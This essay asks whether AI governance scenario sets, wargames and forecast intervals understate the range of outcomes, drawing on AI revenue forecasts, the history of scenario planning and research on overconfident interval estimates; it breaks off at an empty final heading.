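# Do AI governance scenario exercises systematically understate the range of outcomes?

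## What intervals, scenarios and wargames say about the future

AI governance scenario exercises are structured explorations of possible futures with advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, think tanks and AI companies use them to test how a law, a budget or a security plan would hold up if AI developed faster, slower or more dangerously than they expect. Some exercises consist of a handful of written scenarios. In others, people play ministers and company heads responding to an invented crisis. Every exercise leaves out most possible futures, but the worry is that the ones included are so similar that real events often fall outside the range they cover.

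Testing that worry means knowing what the author of an exercise has claimed, and the claim depends heavily on the format.

### One quantity in three formats

OpenAI and Anthropic together make up most of the market for the most advanced AI models, and both report revenue as a run rate, meaning recent revenue extended to twelve months. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, put their combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic alone reached about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). These add up to about $131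 billion, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. Forecasters have to settle such differences in advance so that their forecasts can be judged later.

An interval is a low and a high value with a stated probability that the truth lies between them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives an 80% chance that Anthropic's run rate will be between $92 billion and $188 billion at the end of May 2027, and the same chance that OpenAI's will be between $64 billion and $144.5 billion a month later. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles. A percentile, or fractile, is the value below which a given share of the forecaster's probability lies, so FutureSearch sees a 10% chance that Anthropic's run rate will be below $92 billion and a 10%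 chance that it will be above $188 billion. Anyone can check the forecast against the result next summer. The OpenAI range may already be too high, because the forecast assumed that the company would end 2026 at $63–68 billion.

Adding the ends of the two firms' intervals gives a combined range of $156 billion to $332.5 billion, but this is an 80% interval only if the firms' results rise and fall together. If their results were independent, a bad year at one firm would often coincide with a good year at the other, and the 80% interval would narrow to roughly $175–305 billion.

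A forecast interval's stated probability matters as much as its endpoints. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes at Planned Obsolescence, predicted a combined December 2026 run rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. This is a 60% interval, so although it looks wide, Cotra expected the actual figure to fall outside such ranges two times in five.

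A scenario set is a small number of described futures for readers to consider together, usually without probabilities. You and Bye sketch two storylines that could serve as a scenario set for AI revenue. In one, the market matures and growth slows from tripling every year to doubling, then to 50%, then to the 20–30% of established technology firms. In the other, AI transforms the whole economy and revenue keeps tripling. From August's $105 billion, doubling would bring revenue to $210 billion a year later, and tripling would bring it to $315 billion. If revenue turned out to be $150 billion, it would fall outside the range between those two values, so the set would not bracket it. That alone would not make the storylines wrong, because You and Bye gave no odds that the truth would fall between them.

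The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office considers each scenario plausible and coherent, but describes the five as tools, not predictions. It expects the real future to mix elements of them and does not assess how likely each one is.

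For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts struck out the ones they judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Judging a combination implausible is a forecast, although it isn't presented as one. Experts then voted for the five of those 13 that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses the same method and adds a sixth uncertainty.

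A forecast can also combine an interval with scenarios. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) put OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 at $39 billion, with an 80% interval of $11–70 billion and a scenario for each end. The high end required AI agents that could replace human workers in customer service, software engineering and research. In the low-end scenario, Microsoft became a serious competitor, staff left faster and data centre capacity ran short.

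In a game, players try to earn revenue. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, an exercise about a race to advanced AI in which four teams play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, every team proposes two policy actions in its own words and allocates its AI research effort, without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and adjusts each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. For instance, a company team might use one action to sell coding agents to a defence ministry, and the facilitator would decide whether the sale goes through and how much it adds to the team's budget.

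The designers of such a game choose the actors, a few countable resources and a "technology tree", which shows which advances depend on which others. The facilitator decides on one consequence for each move. Neither says how likely anything is. Each play produces one path, so a range of outcomes appears only after many plays. That range still depends partly on what the facilitators know and believe, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge about their own 43 games.

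### Where the formats came from

Scenario planning grew out of American defence research in the 1960s, when the strategist Herman Kahn pioneered it at the RAND Corporation. Businesses took it up because of Royal Dutch Shell, which came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals after its planners had worked with scenarios. Pierre Wack, who had led that work, popularised the method among managers with two articles in 1985. Shell's approach, known as "intuitive logics", descends from Kahn's and is still the one academics discuss most, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Shell is only one case, though, and people retell it because it succeeded. Armies had long used wargames to train officers, and by the 1960s analysts were also using them to study nuclear war.

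A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and respond to a scripted situation as it unfolds. In a wargame, opposing players make choices that change what happens next. A facilitator, a separate panel (a "white cell"), a table of rules or a throw of the dice determines the result of each move, a step gamers call adjudication. The script of a tabletop exercise largely fixes the range of outcomes in advance, while players in a wargame can reach outcomes the designers never thought of, provided the adjudicator finds them believable.

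Writers use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games mostly by size, from decision games that take an hour or two to full-scale wargames that last days and need months of preparation. They call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although it is a wargame in the sense above because its teams compete and their moves drive the story.

### Hit rates and calibration

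Of the three formats, only intervals come with their own standard of success. The hit rate is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Calibration means that the hit rate matches the stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value about 80% of the time. Overprecision means that the intervals are too narrow, so the hit rate falls below the stated probability.

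Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, also require the misses to split evenly, so an 80% interval should have 10% of outcomes below it and 10% above. They warn that a correct average can hide errors that cancel. A forecaster's 80% intervals may contain 80% of outcomes overall even if they are far too wide for AI test scores and far too narrow for AI revenue, and therefore unreliable for both.

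A forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by always giving a range from zero to infinity, so the usual scoring rule also penalizes wide intervals. The interval score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. Lower scores are better. Here α is the probability left outside the interval, so for an 80% interval α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10.

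In April 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave an 80% interval of about $330 billion to $1.04 trillion for Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. The actual value, in November, was $1.28 trillion. The interval score adds the width of the range to ten times the miss, and lower is better. In billions of dollars, the width was 710 and the miss was 240, so the score was 710 + 2,400 = 3,110. If the range had extended to $1.3 trillion, the score would have been 970. A range from zero to $10 trillion would also have included the actual value, but it would have scored 10,000.

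### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

That forecast may have missed because its range was too narrow, its centre was too low, or something unlikely happened. One result is not enough to tell which. Over many forecasts, a simple model distinguishes between the first two causes.

Suppose the true values scatter around their average in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The forecaster's interval reaches a distance w to either side of its centre, and the centre lies a distance b below the true average. Then

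hit rate = Φ((w − b)/σ) − Φ((−w − b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first term is the chance that the truth falls below the top of the interval, and the second takes away the chance that it falls below the bottom. In a width error, w is too small. In a placement error, b is not zero. An 80% interval with no bias needs a half-width of 1.28σ, and three cases show what happens when one thing goes wrong at a time.

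| Stated 80% interval | w | b | Hit rate | Outcomes above | Outcomes below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right width, no bias | 1.28σ | 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Half the needed width, no bias | 0.64σ | 0 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Right width, centre too low by one σ | 1.28σ | σ | 60% | 39% | 1% |

The hit rate alone does not show whether intervals are too narrow or badly placed, because an interval of the right width would also have a hit rate of 48% if its centre were off by about 1.3σ. The direction of the misses helps distinguish the two, since narrow intervals miss on both sides while badly placed ones nearly always miss on the same side. The two faults also need different remedies. If every scenario in a ministry's set has AI advancing too slowly, adding a still slower one widens the set without making it more useful.

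The distinction between misplaced ranges and ranges of the wrong width blurs somewhat across many exercises. Suppose the centres are too low in some exercises and too high in others, with errors that have a standard deviation of σ. Intervals whose width would be right for accurate centres then contain the outcome only about 64% of the time, with misses on both sides. Anyone who knew the centres were that unreliable should have used a half-width of 1.81σ. Placement errors with no consistent direction therefore call for wider ranges, just as width errors do, while errors that consistently lean one way call for shifting the range.

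### What "systematically" has to mean

Even calibrated forecasters miss regularly, so a list of surprises proves little. The claim that exercises systematically understate the range of outcomes means that they miss more often than chance would explain, that this happens across exercises with different authors and subjects, and that they miss partly because their ranges are too narrow, not only because the ranges are in the wrong place.

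Chance alone rarely produces very low scores on interval forecasts. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% intervals should expect nine to contain the true value. The forecaster will score seven or fewer about 7% of the time, so a score of seven is weak evidence of poor calibration. A score of five or fewer has a probability of about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600, so a forecaster who scores that low is almost certainly poorly calibrated.

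The calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, and AI forecasts often aren't. Revenue, chip sales, share prices and test scores all tend to run high when AI progress is fast. In the extreme case, where ten 90% intervals depend only on the pace of progress, they behave like a single interval, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss all ten at once one time in ten. A batch of forecasts from the same year that all came in too low is therefore much weaker evidence than its size suggests, and the intervals are at least as likely to have been centred too low as to have been too narrow.

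It is harder to show that scenario sets and games understate the range of outcomes, because they include no probabilities to compare with the record. Researchers can count how often past scenario sets bracketed what happened, though even a well-made set of a few scenarios will sometimes miss. For games, they can list the outcomes of repeated plays and look for real developments that never came up. An author who disclaimed prediction may fairly object to both tests, but the objection is weaker where people use the scenarios as a range. The Government Office for Science wants its five scenarios to be a shared baseline across government and recommends them for stress-testing policy. A department that tests a plan against only those five is treating them as the full range, even if they were not meant as predictions.

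## Three answers to the question

### Detailed storylines make people too sure

The worry that scenarios narrow people's sense of the future is older than AI policy. In 2008, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith raised it about projections of energy use and carbon emissions. Analysts wrote scenarios to show how uncertain the future was, but Morgan and Keith argued that the scenarios were more likely to make people underestimate that uncertainty.

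The best-known example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, for which six modelling teams turned four storylines about the world's development into 40 scenarios, all "equally valid" and none with a probability. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, recalls that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider urged the expert group to supply probabilities because users would otherwise have to work them out for themselves, but the group declined.

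Morgan and Keith's argument runs as follows.

1. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic.
2. Detail makes a storyline easier to imagine, so a more detailed storyline seems more probable.
3. A detailed storyline also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome, even ones that are equally or more likely.
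4. Scenario sets consist of a few detailed storylines, typically with no probabilities to correct the impression.

Conclusion: working with scenarios often leaves people overconfident, and they underestimate the range of possible outcomes.

The second premise describes an error because adding detail to a scenario can only make it less probable. If a scenario depends on five developments, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. A reader who finds each step convincing may think the whole scenario will probably happen.

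As for the third premise, FutureSearch's low-end scenario for OpenAI included a surge from Microsoft, a wave of departures and a shortage of data centres. A reader who saw none of these might have concluded that OpenAI's growth was safe. Growth did stall in autumn 2026, though at a higher level than the forecast's central estimate, and the reported cause was a disappointing new model.

Morgan also quotes W. Larry Gregory, an advocate of scenarios, who listed as one of their advantages that practitioners can use them to make a client think an event is more likely. Morgan called this "very troubling (and almost certainly true)".

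The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. If vivid stories seem too probable, the effect on someone's range depends on which stories they read. A civil servant who had never taken very fast AI progress seriously might read "Take-Off", the most extreme of the UK government's five AI futures, and give that possibility more weight, which would widen their range. The premises imply narrowing only where the storylines lie closer together than the real possibilities do, or where readers stop looking for other possibilities. Morgan's own research centre, the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, treated the matter as open. The discussion questions in its *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) include whether Morgan and Keith's concerns about scenarios are "overblown".

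Morgan doesn't think adding a probability to each storyline would solve the problem, because a scenario that traces one exact path has a probability of zero, as does AI revenue of exactly $210 billion. Probabilities apply to ranges of outcomes, such as revenue between $150 billion and $250 billion. Morgan would therefore start with the quantity being forecast, list every development that could make it very high or very low, and have critics go over the lists repeatedly.

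### Scenarios are not ranges

Shell's planners first tried a wide range of scenarios, but even top managers accustomed to risking millions on exploratory wells could not use them. The planners presented four futures in the early 1970s: one without surprises, one in which oil-producing states tripled their tax take, one with half the usual economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, says that the set covered a wide span of possible futures and that each was internally consistent.

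Wack's team wrote its next set in 1972, with three scenarios in which oil ran short around 1975 and three in which supply proved sufficient. The second group was meant to show how much would have to go right. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required enormous finds in every oil region at once, producer countries content to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of the necessary finds. If those chances were independent, the probability of three regions all succeeding would be only 2.7%. The detail made a comfortable story less believable, the opposite of the effect that worries Morgan and Keith, because the planners made managers count the conditions.

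The presentation went well, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack decided that the team had been pursuing the wrong goal. It had tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass it when later compared with reality. From then on, it tried to change how managers pictured the world. Rafael Ramírez and others at Oxford's Saïd Business School have since developed a method with the same purpose.

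1. In turbulent conditions, nobody can give possible futures precise probabilities.
2. Strategies often fail because they rest on assumptions that an organisation's leaders share and no longer question.
3. A few plausible stories that contradict those assumptions can lead people to question them. A wide span of outcomes does not do this by itself.

A scenario set succeeds if its users come to see their situation differently, so counting how often the outcome fell within the range of such sets is the wrong way to judge them.

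Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, ask for scenarios that are plausible, challenging and useful, where "plausible" means neither too improbable nor too familiar. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, begin with the "ghost scenario", the future an organisation assumes in its current strategy. In early 2025, executives at Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The strategy team wrote three alternatives set in 2040, varying how far AI replaced workers and how much the government intervened. By Oxford's standard, the exercise was worthwhile if it made the executives rethink their plans, whatever happens to British jobs by 2040.

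A good reason not to read such a set as a range is that Shell's planners included futures they considered nearly impossible. Two later "phantom" scenarios, for example, delayed the oil shock by five and fifteen years to show managers the cost of preparing too early. Scoring the set by its spread would credit Shell with covering futures that its planners had told managers to rule out.

*The Oxford scenario planning approach for public policy with Rafael Ramirez* (OECD, 2024) warns that scenario planning works only with an explicitly defined user and purpose. This suggests a different complaint about AI exercises. A set of five AI futures meant as a shared baseline for every government department has no particular user, so it can't be designed to challenge anyone's unspoken assumptions, however wide a range of outcomes it covers.

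But people who decline to forecast often forecast anyway. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a rapid rise in oil prices as "predetermined" and dropped the scenarios in which supply stayed ample. That was a forecast made with near certainty, and although it came true, managers who believed it would have been worse off than those who ignored it if it had been wrong. Changing people's minds is useful only if their new picture is more accurate than the old one, and checking that requires comparing it with events.

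Organisations also use the results as ranges. Rolls-Royce, one of the Oxford group's own cases, reduced 12 scenarios for 2040 to three and rejected any investment proposal that did not take account of all three. A proposal that would fail in a fourth future could still pass.

The word "plausible" also probably does little to stretch people's thinking. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind UK house prices and Covid deaths. They then asked for high and low values of each that were "probable" for some participants, "plausible" for others and "surprising" for the rest. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £76,000 for probable values, £91,000 for plausible ones and £193,000 for surprising ones. For Covid deaths, the plausible and probable ranges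 did not differ significantly, and the surprising range was again wider. The participants were members of the public who spent about 20 minutes alone at a screen, so the experiment tests the effect of the wording, not of the months of interviews and workshops that Oxford recommends. Still, an AI exercise that merely asks experts for plausible extremes will probably get something close to what they already expect. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, themselves question whether planners must choose between plausibility and probability.

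The usual argument for using scenarios in AI governance is that forecasting has failed. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, points out that AI experts disagree widely and change their answers when the wording of a question changes. Forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, but advanced AI has few precedents. By one analysis, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though an analysis of different AI questions was more favorable. A strategy built on a single predicted future is therefore fragile, and Convergence Analysis recommends testing strategies against several futures alongside forecasting.

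This only delays the forecasting problem. Few strategies will work in every scenario, and Convergence Analysis accepts that someone must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Forecasts can also determine which scenarios are considered. Kilian and colleagues, whose method Convergence Analysis reviews, started with 14 uncertainties whose values combine in 15,116,544 ways. They arrived at four scenarios by surveying experts and looking for clusters in the answers. If the experts are wrong in the same direction, all four scenarios may be wrong in that direction too.

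### The range is in the wrong place

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found this kind of shared error. Almost everyone had expected too little, except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd's conclusion is about forecasts. Only the first premise below is Todd's, and the rest is a reconstruction of how the argument would apply to exercises.

1. Most forecasts of AI have been too low.
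2. The designers of AI exercises get their idea of slow, normal and fast progress from the same experts and trends as the forecasters.
3. Their scenarios are therefore centred too low, and even the fastest may be close to what actually happens.
4. Widening such a set evenly adds as much on the slow side, where events seldom fall, as on the fast side.

Conclusion: the designers should shift the whole range towards faster progress before they think about widening it.

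In the bell-curve model, an 80% interval whose only fault is a centre one standard deviation (σ) too low has a hit rate of 60%. Shifting it up by σ brings the rate back to 80%. Widening it evenly instead requires an interval about 45% wider to reach 80%, and nearly all the remaining misses are still on the high side. If the centre is two σ too low, the interval has to be 2.2 times as wide to reach 80%.

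Energy forecasting includes examples of both faults. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan describes how the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) kept bringing forward the year it expected China to overtake the United States in energy use, yet China did so even sooner. That looks like a placement error repeated across editions.

In the United States, long-term forecasts of energy demand were on average nearly 75% too high. Schweizer, a student of Morgan's, blames overconfidence, meaning that forecasters tend to neglect extreme outcomes. But neglecting the extremes at both ends would make a range too narrow without making it too high, so an average error of that size suggests the ranges were set too high. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, some forecasters gave fairly wide ranges for energy use in 2000, and the actual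 value still fell outside them.

For coal, by contrast, Morgan reports early work by a doctoral student, Lynn Kaack, who calculated prediction intervals for the EIA's forecasts. The intervals were considerably wider than the range of the agency's own scenarios, so the scenarios had a width error. Kaack's first results also went against the claim that energy forecasts are systematically biased.

The main difficulty with the placement argument is that the direction of a bias is much easier to see afterwards. A forecaster who lowered every estimate because of past misses on American energy demand would have done worse on China. AI forecasters who now shift every estimate upwards could overshoot in the same way, as FutureSearch may already have done with its range for OpenAI's 2027 revenue. Shifting estimates makes sense only if the causes of the past misses still apply.

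### Where they disagree

Five disputes separate these positions, and evidence can bear on all of them.

1. Are narrow intervals a real bias? Morgan and Keith rely on people being too sure in general, and not only when researchers put the question in an awkward way. The placement argument doesn't need this. Wack and the Oxford group ask for no intervals at all.

2. Did past scenario sets miss what happened? If Morgan and Keith are right, outcomes should often have fallen outside the sets. Wack and the Oxford group would say that the count proves little. Wack did apply this test to forecasts, though, and printed a major oil company's 1978 range for world oil demand to show how far outside it the 1984 figure fell.

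3. Does taking part in an exercise widen people's expectations? This is the most direct clash, since Morgan and Keith expect participants to become surer and the Oxford group expects them to consider futures they had ignored. Researchers can ask people for ranges before and after. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports such a comparison for specialists on New Zealand's coastal bays, and finds that a workshop can reduce overconfidence. Those specialists were discussing numerical estimates, however, and storylines may have a different effect.

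4. Are the misses on AI due to width or placement? Because forecasts that depend on the same pace of progress tend to miss together, quantities that can move separately are the most informative. If AI abilities ran ahead of the forecasts while their effect on company profits fell short, moving every range upwards would correct one error and worsen the other.

5. What do games leave out? Morgan and Keith wrote about storylines on paper, and a game might make matters worse, because players who have lived through one course of events may find it hard to picture another. It might also help, since an opponent can wreck any storyline. For the placement argument the facilitator matters most: one who expects slow progress will rule that a team's sudden breakthrough fails, and the game will then never reach the futures that follow from it.

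## Are people's intervals too narrow, or is the question badly asked?

Morgan and Keith's worry about scenarios depends on people being generally overconfident. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s by asking people for intervals around quantities that can be looked up, and the intervals miss the true value far too often. Critics reply that the experimenters ask an odd question and then mistake a sensible answer for overconfidence.

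### Students, experts and trivia

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for fractiles, including the 1st and 99th percentiles, of several unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in a year. The resulting 98% intervals missed the true value 42% of the time instead of 2%, as Yaniv and Foster recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997). Alpert and Raiffa first reported this classic result in 1969 and published it in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982). They told their students, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", but such warnings did not solve the problem.

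Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982). In their review and in later experiments, people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth only 30–60% of the time, and attempts to improve them have had modest success.

Most of these experiments tested undergraduates on things they had no reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. People who know a subject might do better. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 40 quantities, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or schooling could not be mistaken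 for effects of expertise.

The researchers told participants to expect about four misses in 40, but the participants averaged about 24. When the answer was a percentage, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the answer was a quantity, such as a number of students or a sum of money, the experts did somewhat better, with 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this gap arose because the students struggled with IT figures in the billions.

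The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, and on the percentage questions they were also narrower, but the experts' hit rate was no better. In the bell-curve model, an unbiased forecaster's hit rate depends only on w/σ, the interval's half-width divided by the typical distance between its centre and the truth. An expert whose errors are half as large as a novice's will therefore miss just as often if the expert's intervals are also half as wide.

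Experts are still worth asking, because a narrow interval near the truth is more useful than a wide one far from it. But it is risky to take their stated confidence literally. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict how often novices' and experts' intervals would contain the right answer on the percentage questions. The students predicted 48% for novices, which was nearly right, and 75% for experts, which was too high. A ministry that invites specialists to an AI exercise because it expects their ranges to be more reliable is probably making the same mistake.

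Studies of people forecasting within their own profession mostly find that their intervals are too narrow. Currency specialists' 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the outcome 40–56% of the time, no better than those of well-informed novices. Auditors estimating account balances were a partial exception. Their 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had first trained the auditors in probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so the training may explain the better results.

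### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Quiz questions are also unlike the questions people answer for a living. Between June 2001 and March 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected 13,346 forecasts of the American stock market, mostly from chief financial officers, for *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Each forecaster gave a low figure for the S&P 500's return over the coming year, with a 1-in-10 chance of the actual return being lower, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance of it being higher. The actual return fell within these 80% intervals 36% of the time.

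The misses split almost evenly, with 30.5% of outcomes below the interval and 33.2% above, which suggests a width error. If the centres are unbiased and the errors follow a normal distribution, the size of that error follows from the hit rate:

2Φ(w/σ) − 1 = 0.363, so w = 0.47σ

An 80% interval has to extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the finance chiefs' intervals were about 2.7 times too narrow. A comparison with past returns gives nearly the same factor. Their average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points, 2.9 times as much.

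The 13,346 forecasts amount to only about a decade of one country's stock market, including the crash of 2008, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return and the one-year periods overlap. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 points, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%, still well below 80%. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, the hit rate was only 59%. Nearly all the misses in that period were on the high side, so intervals from a single stretch of years can look misplaced even when the longer record suggests they are too narrow.

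Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. The researchers asked the finance chiefs how many years it would take a dollar that doubles annually to become a million dollars (the answer is 20). Those whose answers were far off did not give noticeably narrower intervals than the others.

Experience did not fix the problem either, even though the stock market gives forecasters clear, public feedback every year. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and followed individuals who had answered repeatedly. Across 14,800 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the forecaster's interval 31.5% of the time, and after mid-2011 only 24% of the time. The average forecast and the average actual return were both 5.0%, so the forecasters had no general bias up or down.

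The average forecaster widened the next interval by about 2 percentage points after a miss, from 12.3, and narrowed it by 5.6 after a hit. At that rate, someone would need about 14 misses in a row to reach 40.6 points, the width implied by past returns, and a single hit would cancel the widening from nearly three misses. Repeated misses also had less effect, with the first adding 3 points and the ninth adding nothing. The forecasters who started with the worst calibration adjusted least.

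Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of a forecaster who learns correctly from evidence but starts out too certain. Someone convinced that returns hardly vary will treat a terrible year as a fluke. Part of the adjustment may not be learning, because an unusually narrow interval is more likely to miss, and the same person's next interval will probably be wider whether or not the first one missed.

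People who write AI scenarios get much worse feedback than this. They can check a workshop's range for 2030 against only one outcome, years later, when they may have moved on.

### Economists, and the effect of looking further ahead

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists assign probabilities to preset ranges, such as growth of 0–1% or 1–2%, instead of naming their own intervals. They are still overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 of these forecasts made since 1968, in which the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

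Averaging all those forecasts hides a difference between short and long horizons. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed took the survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and divided the squared error by the variance each forecaster had implied. A ratio of one means forecasters know how wrong they are likely to be. The ratio was between two and four for horizons of one to two years. It was below one for horizons under a year, so the economists were more accurate than they thought.

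Variance is in squared units, so a ratio between two and four means that the forecasters' ranges were 1.4 to 2 times too narrow. If outcomes followed a bell curve, their 80% intervals would have contained 48–64% of them. The forecasters were therefore less overconfident than the finance chiefs, though the estimates are rough. For inflation, Del Negro could not rule out good calibration at any horizon.

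The short-horizon result probably arises because the forecasts are for calendar years. By the fourth quarter most of the year has passed, and forecasters seem to underestimate how much they already know about it. At longer horizons they have to rely more on their own models of the economy, and Del Negro concludes that they are much worse at this than they realise.

The finance chiefs were better calibrated over ten years than over one, so overprecision does not always grow with the horizon. Their intervals for the average annual return over a decade were 9.4 percentage points wide, compared with 12.4 in the historical record, which made them only about 1.3 times too narrow. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a decade, which makes the average easier to bound. The comparison is weak, however, because the period from 1950 to 2011 contains only six separate decades.

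Whether people's intervals are too narrow seems to depend on how quickly the real uncertainty grows compared with the width they habitually give. For AI, it often grows fast. After one year, revenue that triples annually is 1.5 times as large as revenue that doubles annually from the same starting point. After four years, it is about five times as large. A fixed margin around a best guess will therefore be tolerable at first but too narrow later.

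### The case against the range question

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) collected 80% intervals in two ways. In the usual way, they asked people for a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the other, they asked separately for a number people were 90% sure was too low and a number they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should produce the same interval, but the intervals from the range question contained the answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% for those from the two separate questions.

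So the range answers fell 41 points short of 80%, and wording alone accounted for 18 of those points. Converting hit rates into interval widths makes this easier to compare with the other studies. The last column below assumes unbiased centres and normally distributed errors.

| Intervals | Stated probability | Hit rate | Times too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKenzie and colleagues, percentage questions | 90% | 41% | 3.1 |
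| Soll and Klayman, range question | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Soll and Klayman, two one-sided questions | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Ben-David and colleagues, stock returns to 2011 | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Boutros and colleagues, stock returns to 2017 | 80% | 31.5% | 3.2 |

The finance chiefs were also asked one-sided questions, so the range wording can't explain their results. Alpert and Raiffa also asked for fractiles. One could still argue that the finance chiefs saw all three blanks together on one form and filled them in as a range around their best guess.

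Yaniv and Foster think that people give narrower answers to the range question because they answer it as they would in conversation, where a useful answer has to be informative as well as correct. In an earlier experiment, they asked people to compare two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the right answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the first estimate, although only the second included 159.

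Their 1997 study tested whether people who produce estimates make the same trade. One group gave 95% intervals for 42 facts, such as the height of Mount Everest. Another gave a best guess with a margin of error. A third answered as if a friend had asked, choosing from scales marked in units such as centuries, decades or years. The groups' intervals contained the truth 43%, 45% and 55% of the time, though the third group's figure falls to 46% if answers that covered the whole scale are excluded. The widths did not differ significantly, so people asked for 95% intervals gave roughly the ranges they would have given a friend.

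The widths were still informative, because a person's wider intervals tended to go with larger errors (correlations of 0.7 to 0.8). Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an interval as a signal of how far off the speaker is likely to be, so that "1920 to 1930" means "probably within a decade or two".

To contain the truth 95% of the time, the median participant's intervals would have had to be 17 times as wide, and even the best participant's would have had to be five times as wide. Someone who guessed that the United States had 200–260 million people would, after widening the interval 17 times, have to say "between less than zero and 740 million". Students who heard about such results complained that intervals that wide would be worthless.

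If errors followed a bell curve, as the table assumes, a 43% hit rate for 95% intervals would imply a factor of only about 3.5, not 17. The actual factor is larger because a few answers to such questions are wildly wrong. One-year stock returns are close to normally distributed, so 2.7 is a fair estimate for the finance chiefs. When estimates can be off by a factor of ten, the same arithmetic gives too small a correction, especially for intervals meant to be nearly certain.

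### Guessing without believing

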